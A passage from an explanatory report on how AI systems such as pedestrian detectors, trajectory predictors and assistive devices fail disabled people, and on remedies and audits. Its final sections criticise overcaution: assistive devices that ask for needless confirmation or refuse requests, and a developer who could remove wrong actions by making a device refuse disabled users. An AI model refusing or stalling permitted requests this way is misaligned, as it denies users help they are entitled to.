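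An assistant trained with the combined substitute then helped real players. They needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. So a substitute built from only five people can be good enough to train an assistant that helps others, probably because people who play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard build houses in broadly similar ways. It would be risky to expect the same of a substitute built from five wheelchair drivers, who may differ much more in how they use their hands.

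### One model for everybody

A general model of human behavior might spare developers from building a new substitute for every task. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a language model that reads an ordinary-language description of a psychology experiment and predicts each choice a participant will make. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes how researchers adapted an existing language model using Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In one learning task, Centaur reproduced both the average and the range of strategies that people used, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate more than a typical person.

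But Psych-101 contains little information about its participants. It omits their ages and socioeconomic status, and most come from Western countries, according to heise online's *Study*. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), acknowledges that Psych-101 neglects experiments with information about individual differences. Without these details, nobody can use the records to check whether Centaur predicts the behavior of older or disabled people as well as that of others. A model can reproduce several common strategies and still miss a rare one. The developers plan to quadruple the data and include a broader range of people, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Wider recruitment will help auditors only if the new records also describe the participants.

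*Not Even Wrong* (2025) praises Psych-101 for bringing so many experiments into one format but questions whether predicting behavior amounts to explaining it. The distinction matters for assistance, as it does for reward inference, because a model can predict a man's rebounds perfectly without inferring that he never wanted to go right.

### Language models that play the user

Developers can also instruct a language model to act as a person. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training future chatbots this way, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would do better if it asked questions when the task was unclear, but it would also learn from any differences between the simulated user's behavior and that of real users.

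Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well such role-play represents people by comparing four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models could misportray a group, giving answers closer to what outsiders imagine its members would say than to what the members said themselves. They also flattened groups, producing less varied answers than real members gave. The paper attributes both faults to the models' training. Internet text seldom identifies its author's background, so a model learns about a group partly from what others write about it, and training favors likely answers over unusual ones.

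Flattening could easily mislead the designer of an assistant. Suppose that 60 of 100 blind users want short descriptions of their surroundings and 40 want detailed ones. If a language model simulates 100 blind users and always gives the most likely answer, all 100 answers will favor short descriptions, and the designer may drop the detailed option. Sampling answers according to the model's probabilities would reproduce the split only if those probabilities matched the real shares. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson describe ways of prompting that reduce both faults, and they accept that simulation may be justified when it supplements human participants or spares them harm. The models they tested are now old, so both faults need to be measured again in current ones.

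Simulations can be more faithful when they use information about a real individual instead of a group label. But each interview-based simulation in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* required an interview with the person it represented, so researchers using this method must still recruit people, even if they don't have to ask them every question. Interviews also record what people say but not how they move, and a simulated wheelchair driver would need both.

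## What reduces the disparities

A remedy can help only if it addresses the cause of the error. If a detector was trained on too few images of wheelchair users, adding more should help. If it fails because the street is dark, a different sensor may help more. Neither change will correct a predictor that doesn't account for the direction a wheelchair has been moving.

### Choosing whose data to collect next

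The Texas mobility audit came with a remedy for groups that have too few examples. Kumar and colleagues imagine a company that acquires people's location histories in batches and can choose whom to add. After each batch, it retrains the model and measures accuracy for each group. Each remaining member of group g then has a chance of selection proportional to

1 / [z_g × (x_g + 1)]^β

where z_g is the model's accuracy for the group, x_g is the number of its members already in the training data, and β sets how strongly the method favors groups with low values of either. At β = 0, everyone has the same chance. Suppose the data include 900 people from one group, with an accuracy of 50%, and 100 from another, with an accuracy of 40%. At β = 1, a person from the second group is about 11 times as likely to be picked as a person from the first. At β = 100, the next person will almost certainly come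 from the second group.

The team tried this in Tarrant County with two models. The first learns from a network linking people to places. The second is a transformer that learns from sequences of visits, and it is the weaker of the two. The table shows accuracy after the last batch.

| Group | Network model, random selection | Network model, β = 100 | Transformer, random selection | Transformer, β = 100 |
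|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 52.3% | 29.9% | 29.7% |
| Hispanic | 48.8% | 49.3% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| Black | 46.4% | 48.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Asian | 45.0% | 47.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Everyone | 50.1% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 28.1% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of up to 40% in the sum of the gaps between every pair of groups. By the last batch, this sum had fallen by 37% in the network model but only 8% in the transformer. The reductions were larger in early batches, when overall accuracy was slightly lower than with random selection.

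The "groups" here are clusters of people with similar travel patterns, so the experiment doesn't show that the method narrows racial gaps. Grouping people this way could help those who are atypical, because a developer could look for clusters of unusual movement without knowing who is disabled. But the method can only pick from people already in the data, and only about 60 of the 90,000 people that Fernández Llorca's team labeled in driving datasets were wheelchair users.

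### Synthetic wheelchair users

Developers can also generate the missing examples. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *WheelPose*, did this for pose estimation, which means locating a person's joints in a picture. A widely used model, Detectron2, sometimes placed wheelchair users' legs on the wheels or the upper body, and it failed to find one wheelchair dancer at all. The team made new training images in four steps:

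1. They selected 100 recorded human movements and had an AI model generate 100 similar ones from written descriptions.
2. They attached each figure's legs to a virtual wheelchair and varied the angles of the leg joints by up to 10 degrees.
3. Thirteen people who use wheelchairs every day watched the animations and rated how difficult each movement was for them and how often they made it. The team could then drop the least realistic movements.
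4. A game engine placed figures with varied bodies and clothes in front of random backgrounds, with random lighting and camera positions. It labeled the joints automatically and produced 70,000 images in about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

They then trained Detectron2 further on these images and tested it on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from YouTube videos. For comparison, they also trained it on synthetic images of people without wheelchairs. The scores are average precision. The first row averages over loose and strict standards for how well a box must fit.

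| Task | No extra training | Synthetic people without wheelchairs | Synthetic wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, all standards | 35.2 | 31.0 | 69.5 |
| Detection, IoU of at least 0.5 | 71.5 | 63.6 | 90.8 |
| Detection of medium-sized figures | 3.2 | 6.3 | 59.8 |
| Detection of small figures | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Locating joints | 63.1 | 53.3 | 67.9 |

Adding more synthetic people of the usual kind made the model worse on most measures (middle column). A wheelchair version with the same backgrounds and body models scored 68.7 for detection, so the wheelchairs and seated postures account for most of the gain.

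The near-doubling of the score from 35.2 to 69.5 exaggerates how often the old model missed people. At the looser standard, the score rose from 71.5 to 90.8, which is still a large improvement. Much of the remaining gain came from boxes that fit better, since the old model often cut off part of the person. Even after the extra training, the model detected very few of the smallest figures, so it would give a car little early warning.

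The extra training also introduced new errors. The share of hips the model located correctly fell by 19%. The model drew legs on people who had none, and it sometimes put a person in an empty wheelchair. Huang and colleagues had modeled only people with four limbs and feet fixed to the footrest, so their images could not have included Adam, who pushes himself backward with his feet. The 13 raters all had spinal cord injuries, so they might not have noticed movements that are common among people with cerebral palsy. Using their ratings to drop the least realistic 10% of movements improved the score for joints by only 0.3 points more than dropping a random 10%.

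A driving simulator can add movement and traffic. In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) added wheelchair users and blind people with canes to CARLA, a simulator for developing automated vehicles. They generated 72,000 images and collected 383 real ones, which showed 264 wheelchair users. The task was to outline each person exactly and name the right category. The table gives average precision on real images for a model pretrained on general photographs.

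| Further training | Wheelchair users | Pedestrians without a wheelchair or cane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| Simulated images | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Real images | 28.2 | 39.0 |
| Both | 30.3 | 38.5 |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because that model did not have to distinguish wheelchair users from other pedestrians. In the other rows, simulated images were a poor substitute for real ones and helped only modestly when added to them. When the team started from a model trained on street scenes, adding simulated images to real ones raised the score for wheelchair users by 0.6 points.

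It is unclear why synthetic images worked so much better in *WheelPose*. Drawing a box is easier than tracing an outline, and the random backgrounds in *WheelPose* may have kept the model from relying on the look of one simulated world. Neither paper tests these explanations.

Large numbers of examples did not close the gap in the simulator either. After training on simulated images, a model that only had to find people scored 31.3 on wheelchair users and 62.8 on pedestrians without aids. In a harder version of the task, which also required naming categories, the score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0 when their chairs had designs missing from the training data. Scores were lowest for canes, at below 2 on real images. The best result in a later public competition was still only 8%, according to Ohn-Bar (2023), in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots*. These models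 are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem with unfamiliar designs could easily persist.

Synthetic data are cheap, and they let developers simulate near-crashes without endangering or filming anyone. But developers may stop recruiting disabled people because doing so no longer seems necessary. Huang and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend using synthetic data alongside real data.

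### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also keep the same data and change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, in which a small group hardly counts. Worst-group training instead solves

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for all the numbers the model learns, and L_g(θ) is its average error on group g. In practice, training repeatedly gives more weight to the group with the highest error. In the earlier example, worst-group training would select Model B, whose highest group error was 2.0, over Model A, whose highest was 5.0.

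This addresses conflicts between groups, but it adds no information about anyone. A large network can memorize the 60 wheelchair users in its training data, which brings the highest training error close to zero, and still fail to detect a new one. Developers therefore have to limit memorization, for example by stopping training early, and check the worst group's error on people the model has not seen. Wilson and colleagues tried a milder version of the idea, giving extra weight to darker-skinned people, but it barely narrowed the gap.

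The method also behaves badly when one group is simply hard to predict. Suppose a developer can choose between two other models:

| | Typical adults | Children | People whose movements are hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Model D | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Worst-group training selects D, which lowers the third group's error by 0.1 but makes predictions much worse for adults and children. One correction is to subtract from each group's error the lowest error that seems achievable for that group, then minimize the largest excess. If separate models for the three groups reach errors of 0.9, 1.8 and 3.8, and these are used as the lowest achievable errors, the largest excess is 0.2 for C and 1.7 for D, so the corrected method selects C. But a separate model for a very small group may do badly only because it has little data, and the correction would then discount errors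 that more data could fix.

Worst-group training also protects only the groups on the developer's list. Focal loss needs no list because it gives more weight to any example the model predicts poorly. It multiplies each example's error by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual weight and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. Ni and colleagues used a variant of focal loss because people with mobility aids were rare in their thermal images. It raised the overall score from 88.7 to 89.1, but they give no separate scores for the rare classes, so it is unclear who benefited. Focal loss can also give more weight to annotators' mistakes, because a model tends to give incorrect labels a low probability.

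### A sensor that works in the dark

No training objective can recover a person the camera did not record. Thermal cameras detect heat instead of visible light, so darkness hardly affects them. But their images show no color and little texture, and those in this project had only 640 by 512 pixels.

The final detector averaged 89.1 across loose and strict standards, with 89.9 for large figures and 71.5 for small ones. That is a strong result for telling 12 classes apart, including wheelchair, rollator and white cane users. But the team trained and tested it at the same intersection and did not run an ordinary camera beside the thermal ones. The study therefore shows that thermal detection is feasible, but not how much it reduces the disadvantage of disabled pedestrians at night.

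The traffic light also has to give the people it detects enough time to cross. Ni and colleagues set the maximum extra green time to be long enough for 95% of each group. The slowest 5% of people with walking impairments may still be in the road when it ends, even if the detector finds all of them.

### Adapting to one person

A system that meets the same person repeatedly can learn about that person directly. A simple way to do this is to blend the person's own average with the population's:

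estimate = (n × personal average + k × population average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the person, and k sets how many are needed to outweigh the population estimate. Suppose most people cross a street at 1.3 meters per second, one woman crosses at 0.6, and k is 5. Without any information about why she walks slowly, the system predicts 1.3 at first, 0.95 after five crossings, and 0.74 after twenty.

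Learning from the right person can matter a lot. In simulations by Schettino and colleagues, wheelchair drivers were slower with help learned from the wrong driver than with no help. Personalized chatbots also learn from the individual user. Such systems are weakest at the start, when they treat everyone as typical and are most likely to be wrong about someone who isn't. People also change. A driver's steering may differ between morning and evening, so an average over both could fit neither.

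This suits a wheelchair or a home robot better than a car, which usually meets a pedestrian once, for a few seconds. A car can still adapt in that time by comparing its last forecasts with what the person did. If it predicted that a wheelchair would roll 1 meter forward and the chair rolled 1 meter back, the forecast was 2 meters off. The car can then predict a wider range of positions for the person until its forecasts improve. This method doesn't need a category for people who travel backward, but it can't help with someone who is still waiting at the curb.

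Developers often make such ranges wide enough to contain the real path 95% of the time. That figure is an average too. If a group makes up 1% of pedestrians, the ranges could contain the real path for 95.5% of other pedestrians and only 45.5% of the group, and the overall figure would be 95%.

### Slowing down, asking and handing over

Once a system recognizes that it may be wrong, it can choose a safer action. In principle, a car should slow down when

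probability of hitting someone × harm of doing so > cost of slowing down

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone is enough to justify slowing down. A car following this rule would slow down even if its model gave only a 0.1% chance that a wheelchair would roll backward into the car's path. But a car that slowed for every such risk would rarely get up to speed, so developers try to suppress false alarms. Uber added a one-second pause before emergency braking for this reason.

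Ni and colleagues found that a traffic light could avoid most of its failures by wasting slightly more green time. The light ends the extra green time when its cameras no longer detect anyone who needs it. When it did so after one empty image, people got enough time in only 32.3% of cases, because the detector sometimes lost someone who was still crossing. Waiting for two empty images in a row raised this to 95.4% and increased the wasted green time from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. Waiting for five raised it only to 97.0% and wasted 2.3 seconds.

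Leaving difficult cases to a person can reduce mistakes but also make people wait unnecessarily. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* tested whether a vehicle could tell manual from powered chairs before it prepared a ramp and restraints. The best model was right 92.1% of the time on 194 photographs, and 98.0% of the time on the 70% it was most confident about. It would make about 15 mistakes if it classified every photograph and about 3 if it left the other 58 to a person. But it would have been right about roughly 45 of those 58, so most of those riders would wait for help that the vehicle didn't need. The model recognized 84% of powered chairs and 95% of manual ones. If it is also less confident about powered chairs, their users will wait more often.

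Caution can therefore burden the people it should protect. Suppose a robotic arm asks for confirmation whenever it is less than 90% sure what its user wants. A typical user who makes 50 requests a day might have to confirm one of them, while someone with unusual movements might have to confirm 20. If each answer takes that person ten seconds with a switch, they spend more than three minutes a day confirming requests and may reasonably give up on the arm. Handing control to the user can also be useless or dangerous if they can't take it quickly.

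Stopping does not always keep people safe either. Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery robot at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019 that stood on a curb ramp while waiting to cross a street, blocking a doctoral student in a wheelchair. The student reportedly had to wait in moving traffic. The operator, Starship Technologies, paused the service within days of its launch. The robot's designers apparently assumed that waiting was harmless and did not consider who might need the spot where it waited.

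A system that asks only when it is uncertain also fails when it is confidently wrong. In the invented case of the man with a tremor, the chair's standard model assigned a 94% probability to the wrong door. A chair set to ask only below 90% confidence would have driven him there without asking. An accessible stop control that always works is therefore a better safeguard than the system's confidence.

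### The objection to categories

Targeted collection and worst-group training usually depend on dividing people into groups. Whittaker and colleagues object that disability does not fit any fixed set of categories. They argue that adding categories to a dataset will not ensure that disabled people are represented and may require more surveillance. They also criticize tests that sort people by one attribute at a time, because race, gender and class affect who counts as disabled and how others treat them. The social model adds another difficulty, because labeling someone a wheelchair user can't record whether an entrance has steps.

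*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) raises practical versions of the same concern. Statistical tests need enough people in each group, and disability groups are often too small. Combining them into a single "disabled" category gives a larger group but can hide problems that affect only some of its members. A website may work for most wheelchair users but be unusable for people who rely on a keyboard or screen reader. If 10 of 200 disabled participants use screen readers and none of them can use the site, the failure rate for the whole category rises by only 5 percentage points. Trewin and colleagues also share Moura's concern that data on disability can expose people.

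The objection is convincing against treating a complete list of categories as proof of fairness, but weaker against using categories at all. *WheelPose* used one crude category and greatly improved detection for many of the people in it, but its new model drew legs on people without any. Critics predict this kind of harm when a category assumes a standard member. A developer could use a category to find a large failure, then look for people in that category whom the fix leaves out.

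Trewin and colleagues suggest starting with individuals whose data are likely to look very different from the average, such as someone with slurred speech for a speech recognizer. A team would involve them from the first decisions about what to build, and they would help decide what a good result is and which harms to avoid. Huang and colleagues instead had raters judge movements that the researchers had already chosen. When the researchers later consulted two wheelchair users who had each lost a leg, both wanted a skeleton that could match their own bodies.

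Disabled designers might also choose a different remedy, such as giving everyone six more seconds to cross. This would delay drivers, but it would need no cameras and would help people who walk slowly without an aid. Whittaker and colleagues cite the designer Liz Jackson's term "disability dongle" for high-tech products that bypass basic access needs, such as a stair-climbing wheelchair for a building without a ramp.

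Some proposed safeguards give people more control over their data. In a data co-op, the people who supply the data decide how others may use them and share in the profits. Trewin and colleagues also want people to be able to correct their data, challenge a decision, have a human override it, or opt out of the AI. They accept that a system might detect a stutter to switch to a more accurate speech recognizer, but warn that using the same detector to judge a job applicant could be discriminatory and illegal. Any such inference should be visible to the person and optional.

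These safeguards work better for customers than for bystanders such as pedestrians. A few invited people can't represent everyone, as the 13 raters with similar injuries show. Design led by disabled people makes it more likely that someone will anticipate a rare case, but developers still need to test how often the system fails.

### What a useful audit would report

An audit should give the number of people in each group and the uncertainty of every rate. The invented audit at the start of this report shows why:

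| | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| Other pedestrians | 20 of 500 | 4% | 2.6% to 6.1% |

The intervals overlap, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the intervals would run from 7.7% to 12.9% and from about 3.5% to 4.6%. Chance would then no longer reasonably explain the gap. If an audit reports only "10% against 4%", readers can't tell which of these situations applies.

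The count should be the number of separate people, since 50 pictures of one wheelchair user are not 50 independent tests. The wheelchair classification study is a good example. It grouped its 194 test photographs into 109 sets, putting together photographs that may show the same chair or come from the same source, and calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole sets. The best model's accuracy was 92.1%, with an interval of 88.3% to 95.6%.

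Some groups will be too small in a test to give a useful error rate. If a detector finds all 30 people in a test who propel their wheelchairs backward, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. For these groups, Trewin and colleagues recommend specific test cases with expected results, developed with the people concerned. One case might require a car to yield to a person rolling backward in a wheelchair at dusk, and the audit would report whether it did. The audit should also describe the worst failures individually, including anyone the system missed in frame after frame, because an average over frames can hide a person who was never detected. Repeating the same cases after each update would show whether an update that improved the average had made the system worse for someone.

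Finally, the audit should measure the effects of errors. For a car, it should report for each group how often the car failed to brake in time, how close it came to people and how long they waited to cross. For an assistive device, it should count refusals, requests for confirmation and abandoned tasks as well as wrong actions. If it counted only wrong actions, a developer could eliminate them for disabled users by making the device refuse their requests.
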